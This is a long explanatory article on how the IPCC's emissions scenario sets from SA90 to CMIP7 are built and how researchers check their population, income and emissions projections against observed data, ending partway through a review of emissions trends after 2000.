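# Checking long-run emissions, population and income scenarios against what happened: the track record of the IPCC scenario sets

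## What the IPCC scenario sets are and how they are built

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has published six major assessments since 1990. Any estimate of how warm the world will be in 2100 depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit until then. Nobody knows how much that will be, because it depends on how many people there are, how rich they get and what they burn for energy, so the IPCC's reports rely on scenarios.

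A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future might develop, not a prediction that it will. It consists of a table of figures to 2100 for population, income, energy use and emissions, and newer scenarios also include a written story. Researchers publish scenarios in sets that span a range of futures. Six sets have appeared since 1990, and the oldest starts in 1985, so it can be compared with decades of real data. How to interpret a comparison depends on how researchers built the numbers, and the method has changed with almost every set.

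### The six sets

The last row of the table refers to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments to compare results. CMIP7 is its seventh round.

| Set | Published | Makers | Scenarios | Starts from | Climate policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | IPCC expert group, mostly US and Dutch | 4, plus a variant | 1985 | In two of the four |
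| IS92 | 1992 | IPCC | 6 | 1990 (estimated) | None beyond what existed |
| SRES | 2000 | IPCC, with six modelling teams | 40 | 1990 | None |
| RCPs | 2011 | Researchers outside the IPCC | 4 | 2005 | In the lower ones |
| SSPs | 2017 | Researchers outside the IPCC, with six modelling teams | 105, from 5 storylines | 2005 (2015 in the CMIP6 versions) | None new in baselines; yes in the rest |
| CMIP7 | 2026 | ScenarioMIP, a project within CMIP | 7 | 2023 | In all, from rollback to rapid cuts |

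The makers of SA90 worked backwards from the atmosphere. As they explained in the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* of 1990, they first chose four outcomes. The combined heating effect of all greenhouse gases would match a doubling of pre-industrial carbon dioxide (CO2) by 2030, by 2060 or by 2090, or it would level off before getting that far. Then they looked for assumptions about growth, energy and farming that produced those outcomes in a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and checked the results with a second model from the Dutch institute RIVM. Each scenario is the average of a version with high economic growth and a version with low growth. From 6.0 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) in 1985, yearly emissions climb to 22.4 GtC by 2100 in the highest scenario and drop to 2.7 GtC in the lowest of the four. (The older sets count carbon and the newer ones count CO2. One tonne of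 carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2.)

Climate modellers relabelled the four SA90 scenarios as Scenarios A to D and called A "Business-as-Usual". *Emissions Scenarios from the Response Strategies Working Group*, the one-page IPCC appendix that describes them, gives all four the same population path, towards 10.5 billion people, and the same set of economic growth rates. Only technology and environmental controls differ, so SA90 is of little use for testing a range of population projections.

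IS92 followed two years later, with six scenarios lettered a to f. This time population, income and fossil fuel supplies also varied, and CO2 emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from 4.6 to 35.8 GtC. The IPCC had dropped the "Business-as-Usual" label after criticism at its own sessions, but according to its later review of the set, researchers often called IS92a the business-as-usual scenario and used it as their only reference. A 1994 evaluation had urged them to use all six, and found no objective basis for calling any one the most likely.

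The next set takes its name from the Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, which more than 50 authors from 18 countries wrote for the IPCC. It was the first IPCC set to start from storylines, written narratives that modellers turn into numbers. In the A1 storyline, the economy grows very fast and poor regions catch up with rich ones. In A2, regions are self-reliant and birth rates fall slowly. B1 and B2 both lean towards sustainability, B1 through global solutions and B2 through local ones. World population in 2100 is 7 billion in A1 and B1, 10.4 billion in B2 and 15 billion in A2.

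Six teams used their own models to turn the four storylines into 40 scenarios. The IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) uses one run, the marker scenario, to represent each storyline, and adds two further examples for A1, one heavy on fossil fuels (A1FI) and one mostly free of them (A1T). It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and describes the markers as no more or less likely than the other runs.

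### Forcing levels and societies

After SRES the IPCC stopped making scenarios itself, and outside researchers took over. They also split the job in two.

The four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) are defined by their radiative forcing, the extra energy that human changes to the atmosphere trap, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). They reach roughly 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 W/m² by 2100. For comparison, the SA90 group estimated the forcing from a doubling of CO2 at 4.3 W/m². Each RCP includes emissions and concentrations but is not tied to a particular population or income, since many different societies could produce the same forcing. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compares four generations of scenarios with real data, but it checks the RCPs only against actual emissions because they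 have no population or income paths.

The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) are five storylines about how societies might develop. They differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change. Both are easy in SSP1 ("sustainability") and hard in SSP3 ("regional rivalry"). In SSP4 ("inequality"), cutting emissions is easy but adapting is hard. In SSP5 ("fossil-fuelled development"), societies are rich enough to adapt, but their dependence on coal, oil and gas makes emissions hard to cut. SSP2 is in the middle. Several SSPs closely resemble SRES scenarios. *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017), the overview paper for the set, matches SSP1 with B1, SSP2 with B2, SSP3 with A2 and SSP5 with A1FI.

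A name like SSP5-8.5 combines a storyline, SSP5, with a forcing level, 8.5 W/m² in 2100. SSP1-2.6 combines the sustainable world of SSP1 with emissions low enough for 2.6 W/m². In principle, researchers can pair any storyline with any forcing level by adding more or less climate policy, but Riahi and colleagues reported that many models could not get down to 2.6 W/m² from the storylines where cutting emissions is hard. Where models did reach that level, the carbon price needed differed by a factor of about three between storylines.

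### One scenario from start to finish

SSP5-8.5 is an example of how a scenario is built. A team of experts first wrote a page of text describing a world that trusts in markets and innovation, invests heavily in health and education, and exploits abundant fossil fuels to give everyone an energy-intensive lifestyle. Smaller groups of five to ten people then turned the text into "input tables", which describe in words how modellers should treat factors such as fuel supplies and technology.

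Demographers then projected every country's population by age, sex and education, assuming that better-educated women have fewer children. In SSP5, a well-educated world, population peaks and then falls to about 7 billion in 2100, compared with 12.6 billion in SSP3. Three teams of economists made income projections, and the SSP developers chose one team's as the marker. By 2100, average world income approaches $140,000 per person in SSP5 but stays around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars at purchasing power parity (which corrects for price differences between countries).

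These figures then went into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that turns assumptions about population, income, technology and policy into energy use and emissions. Of the six models used, some solve one period at a time and others optimise over the whole century at once, so they can give different results from identical inputs. The marker for SSP5 came from REMIND-MAgPIE, a model at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. In that storyline, energy demand more than triples over the century and coal takes a growing share of supply. SSP5-8.5 is a baseline scenario, meaning that it contains no climate policy beyond what existed when it was built, and its yearly CO2 emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes (GtCO2) in 2100.

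In the last stage, a simple climate model converts the emissions into concentrations and forcing, and then large Earth system models simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land in detail. For a quick estimate, Hausfather (2026) ran SSP5-8.5 through a simple model in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for Carbon Brief, and got about 4.7°C of warming by 2100. The simulated warming does not feed back into the scenarios. The economy in SSP5 grows at the same pace however hot the planet gets, so that researchers who study climate damage can add the damage themselves without counting it twice.

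Building a scenario involves many human choices. The data people download as "SSP5" come from one model's run of one interpretation of one story. Riahi and colleagues stated explicitly that this run, called the marker, is not meant as a central or median estimate. Other models produced different emissions from the same story. If real emissions diverge from the marker, the error could be in the story, the population and income figures, or only the model.

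### The Kaya identity

There is a simple way to take a scenario's emissions apart, and most of the studies that check scenarios use some form of it. It is named after Yoichi Kaya, who published it in 1990:

CO2 emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

GDP per person is income. Energy per unit of GDP is the energy intensity of the economy, and CO2 per unit of energy is the carbon intensity of the energy supply. The equation cannot be false, because everything on the right cancels except CO2. Its value is in the bookkeeping. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and it follows that the growth rates add up:

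growth of emissions = growth of population + growth of income + growth of energy intensity + growth of carbon intensity

For ordinary yearly percentages, the growth rate of emissions is very close to the sum of the growth rates of population, income per person, energy intensity and carbon intensity. The IPCC's SRES report gives an example. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, population has grown by about 1% a year and income per person by 2%, while energy intensity has fallen by 1% and carbon intensity by 0.3%, so emissions have grown by 1 + 2 − 1 − 0.3 = 1.7% a year.

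Errors in a scenario's growth rates can cancel. If population grows 0.3 percentage points a year too fast and income per person 0.3 points too slowly, projected emissions can be right even though both inputs are wrong. Errors also compound over time. A growth error (projected minus observed annual growth) of half a percentage point makes the projected total about 16% too high after 30 years and more than 70% too high after 110.

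SRES warns that the four factors are neither fundamental causes nor independent of each other. For instance, birth rates depend on income and education, so a scenario that gets income wrong may well get population wrong too.

### Harmonisation and the delay

Estimates of current emissions differ between models and databases, so unadjusted scenarios could start from different values. Modellers therefore adjust every scenario to start from the same observed value in a base year, which is called harmonisation. (SRES uses "harmonized" differently, for the 26 of its 40 scenarios that share the same population and GDP figures.) Up to the base year, a harmonised scenario is just observed data, so its agreement with reality over that period does not count in its favour.

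When the IPCC built the IS92 scenarios, actual figures for 1990, the base year, were not yet available, so it had to estimate them.

Years also pass between building a scenario set and using it. CMIP6 was the modelling round that fed the IPCC's 2021 report. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6*, O'Neill planned for finished scenarios by late 2016, climate model runs in 2017 and 2018, and analysis up to 2020. The historical data in those scenarios stopped at 2015, so by the time results came out, the projections for 2015 to 2020 covered years that had already passed. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) conceded in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, the design paper for the new set, that the projections were "somewhat outdated" by then.

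For CMIP7, the scenario designers harmonised emissions to 2023, the latest year with data for every gas and pollutant needed, so the historical record includes the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked modellers to stay close to current trends for 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios diverge only from 2026. The first climate model runs began in spring 2026, about three years after the harmonisation year, which is a shorter lag than before.

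### With and without climate policy

Two of the SA90 scenarios, Control Policies and Accelerated Policies, require deliberate government action to cut emissions. For the next decade the IPCC's scenarios included no climate policy, because the IPCC's instructions for IS92 and SRES did not allow it. No SRES scenario could assume that countries would carry out the United Nations climate convention or meet the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets.

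The SRES scenarios excluded only policies aimed at the climate. They could include policies on air pollution, education or energy security, as well as technical progress, so B1 reaches low emissions in 2100 without any climate policy. The exclusion complicates comparisons with real emissions, because governments have adopted climate policies since 2000 and none of the 40 scenarios includes any.

The SSP set reintroduced climate policy by including two kinds of scenario. Baseline scenarios assume no climate policies beyond those in place when they were built, and serve as the reference case. Mitigation scenarios add enough policy to reach a chosen level of radiative forcing.

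None of the CMIP7 scenarios is a no-policy baseline. Its designers wanted every scenario to be plausible, and a future without climate policy is hard to reach from a present that already has quite a lot of it. The scenarios instead differ in whether governments keep, strengthen or abandon their existing policies. The reference scenario freezes policy as it stood in 2025, which Van Vuuren and colleagues considered a clearer baseline for judging new measures.

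### The seven CMIP7 scenarios

Each scenario in the new set has a marker from a different integrated assessment model. The emissions and warming figures below are Hausfather's. The warming figures are median estimates from the same simple climate model as before.

| Scenario | Design | Storyline | Marker model | Net CO2 in 2100 (GtCO2 a year) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with policy rollback | SSP3 | GCAM | 55 | 3.3°C |
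| High-to-Low | Like High to mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP5 | WITCH | −1 | 2.8°C |
| Medium | 2025 policies frozen | SSP2 | IMAGE | 34 | 2.9°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium to 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP2 | COFFEE | −9 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Likely to stay below 2°C | SSP2 | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | −9 | 1.8°C |
| Very Low | Back to 1.5°C by 2100, overshooting as little as plausible | SSP1 | REMIND-MAgPIE | −6 | 1.6°C |
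| Low-to-Negative | Back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a larger overshoot | SSP2 | AIM | −25 | 1.7°C |

Negative numbers mean that people remove more CO2 from the air than they emit. The scenarios are now named for what emissions do instead of for their forcing levels. In earlier rounds every climate model received the same CO2 concentrations, but the designers now prefer modelling groups to start from emissions and use their own models to calculate how much CO2 stays in the air.

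The new set has no equivalent of SSP5-8.5 because its designers judged emissions that high to be implausible by now. Its High scenario is not a forecast either, since it would require governments to abandon climate policies and the rapid growth of renewable energy to slow substantially. The modelling teams found that SSP3 and SSP5 gave fairly similar emissions under these conditions, and they chose SSP3 because adapting to climate change is harder in it, which makes it more interesting to impact researchers. The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are implementing, so it excludes national pledges with no measures behind them. Van Vuuren and colleagues warned readers not to treat Medium as the most likely outcome, as people mistakenly did with IS92a.

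Van Vuuren and colleagues defined a "plausible" scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood and acknowledged that this is a subjective judgement. They declined to assign probabilities because, they argued, researchers do not widely agree on the choices needed to calculate them. They expected people to see the High and Very Low scenarios as less likely than those in between, since they designed these two to explore the limits of what is plausible. They also acknowledged that the real future might fall outside the range of the scenarios.

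## What it would mean for a scenario to turn out wrong

The people who build emissions scenarios have long denied that they are forecasting. The IPCC's SRES report called scenarios "neither predictions nor forecasts". Emissions depend on a complex system of population growth, economic development and technical change that nobody understands well, so the IPCC thought it "virtually impossible" to predict them accurately. Taken at face value, this means it is a mistake to check scenarios against what happened. If someone writes six different scenarios for the coming century, at least five will not happen, and that does not mean the writer made an error.

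For a single scenario the objection is mostly right. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, whereas a projection is a claim about how emissions will develop if population, income, technology and policy develop in a given way. The A2 scenario in SRES has 15 billion people in 2100. If the population peaks at 10 billion instead, A2's emissions will probably be far from the real ones, but the reasoning that led from 15 billion people to those emissions might still have been good. Different emissions would show that the reasoning was bad only if the world had followed A2's assumptions.

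However, by including some futures in a scenario set and leaving out others, the designers make claims that real data can contradict. A modeller could work out the emissions of a world with 40 billion people, and that if-then statement might be correct, but the scenario would still not belong in the set.

One claim made for scenario sets is that their range is wide enough. According to the IPCC, the SRES storylines "encompass a significant portion of the underlying uncertainties" in the main driving forces. But O'Neill and Nakicenovic (2008) pointed out in *Learning from global emissions scenarios* that the SRES team's job was to span the range in the published literature, while users often took the result for the full range of plausible emissions. Those two ranges are the same only if the literature already covered everything plausible, and nobody had examined whether it did.

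Designers also claim that their inputs are realistic. Nobody can say what income per person will be in 2090, but the early years of a scenario can be forecast. Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, noted that the income projections in the SSP baselines rest on International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts up to 2018. The IMF means those figures as forecasts, and they remain forecasts when a modeller copies them into a scenario.

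Finally, designers claim that each member of the set is plausible. Parson and colleagues (2007), in *Global-Change Scenarios*, an assessment for the US Climate Change Science Program, argued that this claim is unavoidable because developing and analysing a scenario takes time and money. Anyone who includes a scenario, even a deliberately extreme one, must therefore think it likely enough to be worth the effort.

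When Castles and Henderson criticised how SRES treated economic growth, two of the scenario makers, Nakicenovic and Grübler, defended the set in *IPCC SRES Revisited*, partly by comparing it with then-recent trends in income and CO2 emissions. If a match with such trends supports the scenarios, it is hard to argue that a mismatch cannot count against them.

O'Neill and Nakicenovic reasonably argued that scenarios can help people make decisions even if events later turn out differently. They mentioned a proposal to judge scenarios by their predictive value, their contribution to decisions or how much people learn from them. A set could do badly on prediction and still do well on learning. But someone using an emissions range to decide the height of a sea wall needs the numbers to be about right.

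### The dispute over probabilities

In 2001, soon after SRES came out, the climatologist Stephen Schneider called for experts to say how likely the scenarios were. The IPCC (2007) later summarised the argument on his side, which was that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases. Parson and colleagues recorded that critics of SRES asked how likely emissions in 2100 were to be above the 30 GtC of A2 or below the 5.2 GtC of B1, and whether the 40 scenarios together covered 90%, 99% or all of the probability.

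Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. SRES described its main scenarios as "equally sound", but its organisers said this did not mean equally likely. They also had a practical excuse for not assigning probabilities, since the controversy became prominent only long after the writing team had stopped work.

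Schneider was right about what users would do. According to Parson and colleagues, many later users of SRES counted scenarios or treated every point in the range as equally likely. Both are probability judgements, and poor ones, because the number of scenarios in any part of the range depends on how many runs each modelling team happened to make.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) gave a fuller defence of the refusal to assign probabilities in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They argued that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various inputs are, or how to rank the outcomes. Researchers can derive a probability distribution for a physical quantity such as climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when CO2 doubles) by fitting a model to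 temperature records that go back to 1856. Social and economic drivers are harder to assign probabilities to, because they affect each other and change over time, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Lempert and colleagues also worried that officials would believe whichever probabilities suited their own values.

Analysts normally assign probabilities first and then pick the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues proposed starting with a policy instead, running it through thousands of simulated futures, separating the futures where it does well from those where it does badly, and looking for cheap ways to hedge against the bad ones. They would consider probabilities only at the end, by asking how likely severe climate damage would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. They admitted that this also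 takes a lot of subjective judgement about which models, input ranges and policies to include.

This seems a sensible way to make decisions, but the scenarios still need checking. A policy that works in every simulated future is only safe if those futures cover a wide enough range, and anyone who refuses to use probabilities for this reason relies heavily on that being true.

Parson and colleagues found most of the other objections to assigning probabilities to scenarios weaker than they look. One is that a scenario built from a story has no clear boundaries, so it is unclear what a probability would refer to. They answered that a scenario can represent a wide range of similar futures, and that rough terms such as "more likely" can be used where numbers cannot. Another is that a published scenario may change the behaviour it describes, for example by alarming governments into cutting emissions.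 They replied that this would require scenarios to have an enormous influence on governments, and that the same worry applies to scenarios without stated probabilities. A third is that social futures are unknowable, but demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic projections. Weaker knowledge can be expressed as a wider range, although the range may then become too wide to be useful.

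They concluded that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is one number or a few, and weakest when it is a detailed story. They thought the SRES developers may have had a responsibility to say more about how likely their emissions figures were, because most users took only those figures and not the stories SRES began with.

If designers say that a range covers 90% of the possibilities, outcomes should fall outside it about one time in ten, and observers can eventually check whether they do. Without a stated probability, the range can fail only when an outcome falls outside it, and even then the designers can answer that they never promised to cover everything. Researchers have published probability forecasts of emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues chose not to do the same in the CMIP7 design.

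### What "plausible" commits the designers to

The CMIP7 designers require scenarios to have a non-negligible likelihood, which is a probability claim, but they set no numerical threshold. They treat a scenario as implausible if it is too unlikely to matter for the purposes of the exercise. They suggest, as one criterion, that a chain of causes consistent with current science should lead to the outcome. For the low-emission scenarios, they also considered how fast countries could realistically increase emission cuts and the removal of CO2 from the air.

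The definition is vague, but it still allows evidence to rule out scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also found that many CMIP6 paths at the low end of the range had become inconsistent with observed trends in the 2020s.

Data cannot settle the borderline cases, though. With no threshold, one researcher can reasonably call a 2% chance negligible while another reasonably plans for it. Parson and colleagues noted that safety regulators and national security planners routinely focus on risks well below 1% when the consequences are bad enough. A scenario could be worth including for a flood planner yet far too unlikely to be anyone's reference case.

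It also matters who does the judging. A critic writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected in *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On* that the priorities of a small research community drive scenarios that underlie major policy decisions around the world. The designers put their drafts through several rounds of review, some of them public, and consulted an advisory group of about 80 people. This brought in a wider range of views, but the scenarios still depend on judgement.

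### The no-policy problem

Governments have adopted climate policies since modellers built the baseline scenarios, so nobody can observe the world without new policies that a baseline describes. When actual emissions are lower than a baseline, the modellers may have overestimated emissions without new policies, or the policies may have reduced emissions.

Suppose a baseline gives 45 GtCO2 for some year and the real figure is 40. If climate policy had no effect, the baseline was 5 GtCO2 too high. If policy cut emissions by 5, the baseline was right. If policy cut them by 8, emissions without it would have been 48, so the baseline was 3 GtCO2 too low. Whether the baseline was wrong therefore depends on the size of the policy effect, which researchers can only estimate by modelling a world without the policy. This is why it matters so much how far policy was responsible for the fall in high-end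 emissions.

If real emissions exceed every no-policy baseline, the baselines were too low, because climate policy pushes emissions down unless it backfires. When emissions fall below them, the baselines can be judged too high only if somebody can show that policy does not explain the gap.

Modellers have a good reason to make no-policy baselines, because a government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know what happens if it does not. Parson and colleagues pointed out that if modellers assume strict climate policy and find modest emissions, and officials then decide that strict policy is unnecessary, the conclusion contradicts the assumption behind it. An engineer planning a harbour has no influence over world emissions and wants to know what is likely to happen, policies included. For that purpose, a baseline that is too high because governments acted is wrong. Parson and colleagues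 suggested that such users could reasonably leave out the highest paths, since decades of rapid emissions growth would create pressure for governments to step in.

In practice, people have used the same baselines for both purposes. Burgess and colleagues argued that climate policy is now part of business as usual, so the distinction between policy and no-policy scenarios may be obsolete.

The scenarios also leave out climate damage, which causes a similar problem. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledged that they judged their scenarios plausible only on the assumption of no climate impacts, an assumption that matters most for the high-emissions scenarios. Burgess and colleagues gave an example from the older set. In SSP5-8.5, today's developing regions become substantially richer by 2100 than rich countries are now, while other researchers project that the warming in that scenario would make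 many of the same regions uninhabitable. If climate damage slows growth and emissions fall short of the scenario, the modellers can correctly say that they never claimed to include that damage.

### Four tests

Researchers compare scenarios with data in four main ways, and the same set of scenarios can do well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, five baselines all start at 30 GtCO2 in 2005 and reach 34, 37, 40, 43 and 46 in 2020, when actual emissions are 36.

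The simplest check is whether the outcome lies inside the range. Here it does, since 36 is between 34 and 46. An outcome of 33 or 47 would be a failure, and would mean that the designers had made the range too narrow or put it in the wrong place. But any set can pass if its range is wide enough. A range of 0 to 200 GtCO2 would practically never fail, and it would be useless to someone designing a sea wall. This is a real concern for long-range scenarios, since the top of the IS92 range for 2100 is nearly eight times the bottom. The ends of the range also depend on only two scenarios, so one unusual model run can turn a failure into a pass.

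The position of the outcome within the range is more informative. In the invented set, actual emissions are above one scenario and below four. Burgess and colleagues found that actual energy-related CO2 emissions grew more slowly from 2005 to 2017 than in 83% of the baselines from the IPCC's 2014 report and 73% of the SSP baselines. This is not necessarily a failure. If the scenarios were random draws from a well-made probability distribution, an outcome in the bottom 17% would come up about one time in six. They are not random draws, though, because the IPCC collected its 2014 scenarios from modelling teams. It is more reasonable to call the scenarios wrong if outcomes keep landing near the same edge of the range, or drift towards it over time, because that suggests a bias that many modellers share.

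The growth error gives the size of the miss. Burgess and colleagues calculated yearly growth g, in percent, from the logarithm of a quantity X at the start and end of a period of t years:

g = 100 × [ln(X at the end) − ln(X at the start)] ÷ t

The middle scenario of the invented set rises from 30 to 40 in 15 years, or 1.9% a year. The actual value rises to 36, or 1.2% a year, so the scenario's growth rate is 0.7 percentage points too high. There is no agreed threshold for failure. A sensible rule is that the growth error should be small enough not to spoil the projection when it compounds over the period users care about.

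Growth errors are easy to compare between scenario sets with different starting dates, but they depend a lot on which years the researcher picks. When Burgess and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the years of the financial crisis, the income errors for the rich countries of the OECD nearly disappeared. Because their data ended in 2017, they also had to compare projected growth over 2005–2020 with observed growth over 2005–2017, which works only if the projected growth was fairly steady.

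The last check splits the growth error among the four Kaya factors. For the middle scenario, the breakdown could be:

| Growth, % a year | Projected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Income per person | 2.2 | 1.6 | +0.6 |
| Energy intensity | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Carbon intensity | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| CO2 emissions | 1.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |

A large error in any row counts as a failure here, even if the errors cancel and total emissions come out right. This breakdown also partly avoids the no-policy problem. Climate policy has little effect on how many children people have, so modellers cannot blame it for a population error. It acts most directly on carbon intensity, so an error there is much harder to interpret.

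The rows are not completely separate, though, because GDP is the numerator of income per person and the denominator of energy intensity. If modellers project too much GDP but get energy use right, that one error makes income per person look too high and energy intensity too low. Burgess and colleagues suspected that this explained part of the energy intensity errors in Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

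### How long it takes for a difference to show

None of these checks is worth much in the first few years. Consider two paths that both start at 37 GtCO2 a year, one growing by 1% a year and the other by 2%:

| Years after start | 1% growth (GtCO2) | 2% growth (GtCO2) | Higher path relative to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.9 | 40.9 | 5% higher |
| 15 | 43.0 | 49.8 | 16% higher |
| 75 | 78 | 163 | 2.1 times as high |

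Emissions paths with 1% and 2% annual growth end far apart, but after five years they differ by only 2 GtCO2, and a single unusual year can hide that. In 2020 the pandemic cut global CO2 emissions by roughly 5%, and most of the drop was gone a year later. If a 5% shock hits in year five, emissions on the 2% path will be 38.8 GtCO2, almost the same as on the 1% path. A shock of that size in the final year lowers measured annual growth by about 1 percentage point over 5 years, a third of a point over 15 years, and less than a tenth of a point over 75.

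Statistical agencies also correct old energy figures, and databases differ in what they count. Energy agencies report emissions from burning fuel, while the scenario databases add emissions from industrial processes, so Burgess and colleagues had to adjust the figures before comparing them. If revisions and mismatched definitions add up to 2 or 3%, they equal about half the gap between the two paths after 5 years, but only about a sixth of the gap after 15.

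A short record can reveal a large error in a scenario's growth rate but miss a moderate one that becomes serious by 2100. Fifteen years of data are enough to tell 1% annual growth from 2%, but not from 1.3%, because the 1% and 1.3% paths are only about 4.5% apart by then. After 75 years the gap is 25%, which is enough to matter for the climate.

Some scenarios share their early years by design, so even a perfect match in 2045 would not be evidence for CMIP7's High scenario over its High-to-Low scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues expected the differences among all seven scenarios to stay fairly narrow until 2030, so observations before then can do little to tell them apart.

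In SRES, the IPCC warned readers not to judge the plausibility of its storylines solely by extrapolating current trends, because the storylines cover a wide range of possible changes in population, the economy and technology. This is a good argument about a scenario's later decades, but it does not excuse errors in the early years, for which data already exist. An early error also matters later, because actual values would have to grow faster or slower than the scenario projects to return to its path.

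Burgess and colleagues calculated how much faster a quantity must grow to catch up with a scenario that overestimated its growth, and applied the formula to income per person. If a scenario overestimated annual growth by E from 2005 to 2020, actual growth from 2020 must exceed the scenario's by 0.75 × E to draw level by 2040, but only by 3/16 × E to draw level by 2100, because the 15 years of error are spread over 20 or 80 years. If E is 0.7 percentage points, that means an extra half a point a year until 2040 or 0.13 points a year until 2100. A 15-year miss is therefore strong evidence against a scenario's figures for 2040 but rather weak evidence against its figures for 2100.

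### Few independent tests

Six scenario sets and dozens of comparisons provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they are all checked against the same history. With data up to 2020, a researcher can test IS92 over 30 years from 1990, SRES over 20 years from its publication in 2000, and the SSPs over 15 years from 2005. All three comparisons include the years from 2005 to 2020. If the world economy grew more slowly than expected in those years, all three sets could look too high, and the researcher would have counted one surprise three times. The 35 years since 1990 contain only two 15-year periods that do not overlap.

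One or two outcomes falling inside a range are weak evidence that the range is wide enough. A range so narrow that it captures only half of all outcomes would still pass a single test half the time and two independent tests a quarter of the time. It would take five independent tests to bring its chance of passing them all down to about 3%.

Having many scenarios does not solve this, because they are not independent. Of the 40 SRES scenarios, 26 shared agreed population and GDP figures, and the IPCC warned that scenarios within a family are not independent. Parson and colleagues pointed out that published scenarios more generally depend on each other, because researchers use well-known older ones as inputs or test a new model by making it reproduce one. The SSP baselines all drew on the same IMF forecasts for their early years, so when 73% of them grow faster than reality, it is closer to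 one shared mistake than to dozens of separate ones.

Splitting the world into regions provides more information. Burgess and colleagues compared five regions and found that some of the income errors fitted local events, such as the Arab Spring and the Syrian civil war in the Middle East, or the inflation crisis in Venezuela. Those shocks were largely separate, so they come closer to independent tests. But trade and finance tie the regions together, and the 2008 crisis hit several of them at once, so five regions provide fewer than five independent tests.

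## Actual emissions compared with the published ranges

Most checks of the IPCC scenarios look at CO2 from fossil fuels and industry, because every set includes it and statisticians estimate actual emissions every year. Since 2006, researchers have variously reported that these emissions were growing a little more slowly than the scenarios, faster than the worst of them, about as fast as the middle ones, and more slowly than most. The findings differ because the researchers looked at different years, not because any of them made a serious error.

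### The 1990s

Soon after SRES came out, critics claimed that it was already off track. Van Vuuren and O'Neill (2006) tested this in *The Consistency of IPCC's SRES Scenarios to 1990–2000 Trends* by comparing the scenarios' population, GDP, energy use and emissions with newer data. Modellers had calibrated most of the SRES models to figures from 1990 and 1995 and had done most of the calculations well before 1999, so the late 1990s were a real but short test.

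Actual emissions from 1990 to 2000 cannot be used to distinguish between the SRES scenarios, because the SRES team averaged its models' emissions for each of those two years and used the averages in every scenario. A2 and B1, for example, both show emissions from energy and industry rising from 6.0 GtC in 1990 to 6.9 GtC in 2000, or 15%.

The actual increase was 8% according to the US government's Carbon Dioxide Information Analysis Center (CDIAC), 10% according to the US Department of Energy's energy statistics, 11% according to the EDGAR database and 13% according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). SRES therefore overestimated growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year, depending on the inventory. Van Vuuren and O'Neill judged the overestimate acceptable against most of these inventories but considerable against CDIAC's.

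Most of the error came from Asia, where SRES projected a 55% rise in emissions and the IEA and EDGAR recorded 45%. The modellers had expected Chinese emissions to keep growing fast, but growth slowed in the late 1990s. Some data showed a fall, as the economy cooled and the government closed small coal mines. Statisticians later revised Chinese coal use upwards, which reduced the error.

Van Vuuren and O'Neill also compared SRES with projections that the IEA and the US Department of Energy had published since 2000. Only the A1 marker stood out, with emissions above the newer projections, especially around 2010, although the gap had almost closed by 2025. They saw no immediate need for the IPCC to replace the set, but they took near-term errors seriously. This was because the estimated cost of cutting emissions depends heavily on the first few decades, and because a poor match can damage trust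 in a scenario even when it means little for 2100.

### The fast years after 2000

In 2007 the scenarios were criticised as too low. In *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions*, Raupach, Marland and colleagues found that emissions had grown by 1.1% a year in the 1990s and by 3.2% a year from 2000 to 2004, using US Department of Energy figures. CDIAC figures were similar, at 1.0% a year in the 1990s and 3.3% from 2000 to 2005. Raupach and colleagues plotted the data against six SRES scenarios, all starting from observed emissions in 1990. By 2005 emissions were at the upper edge of the range, close to the fossil-heavy A1FI scenario and growing faster than it.

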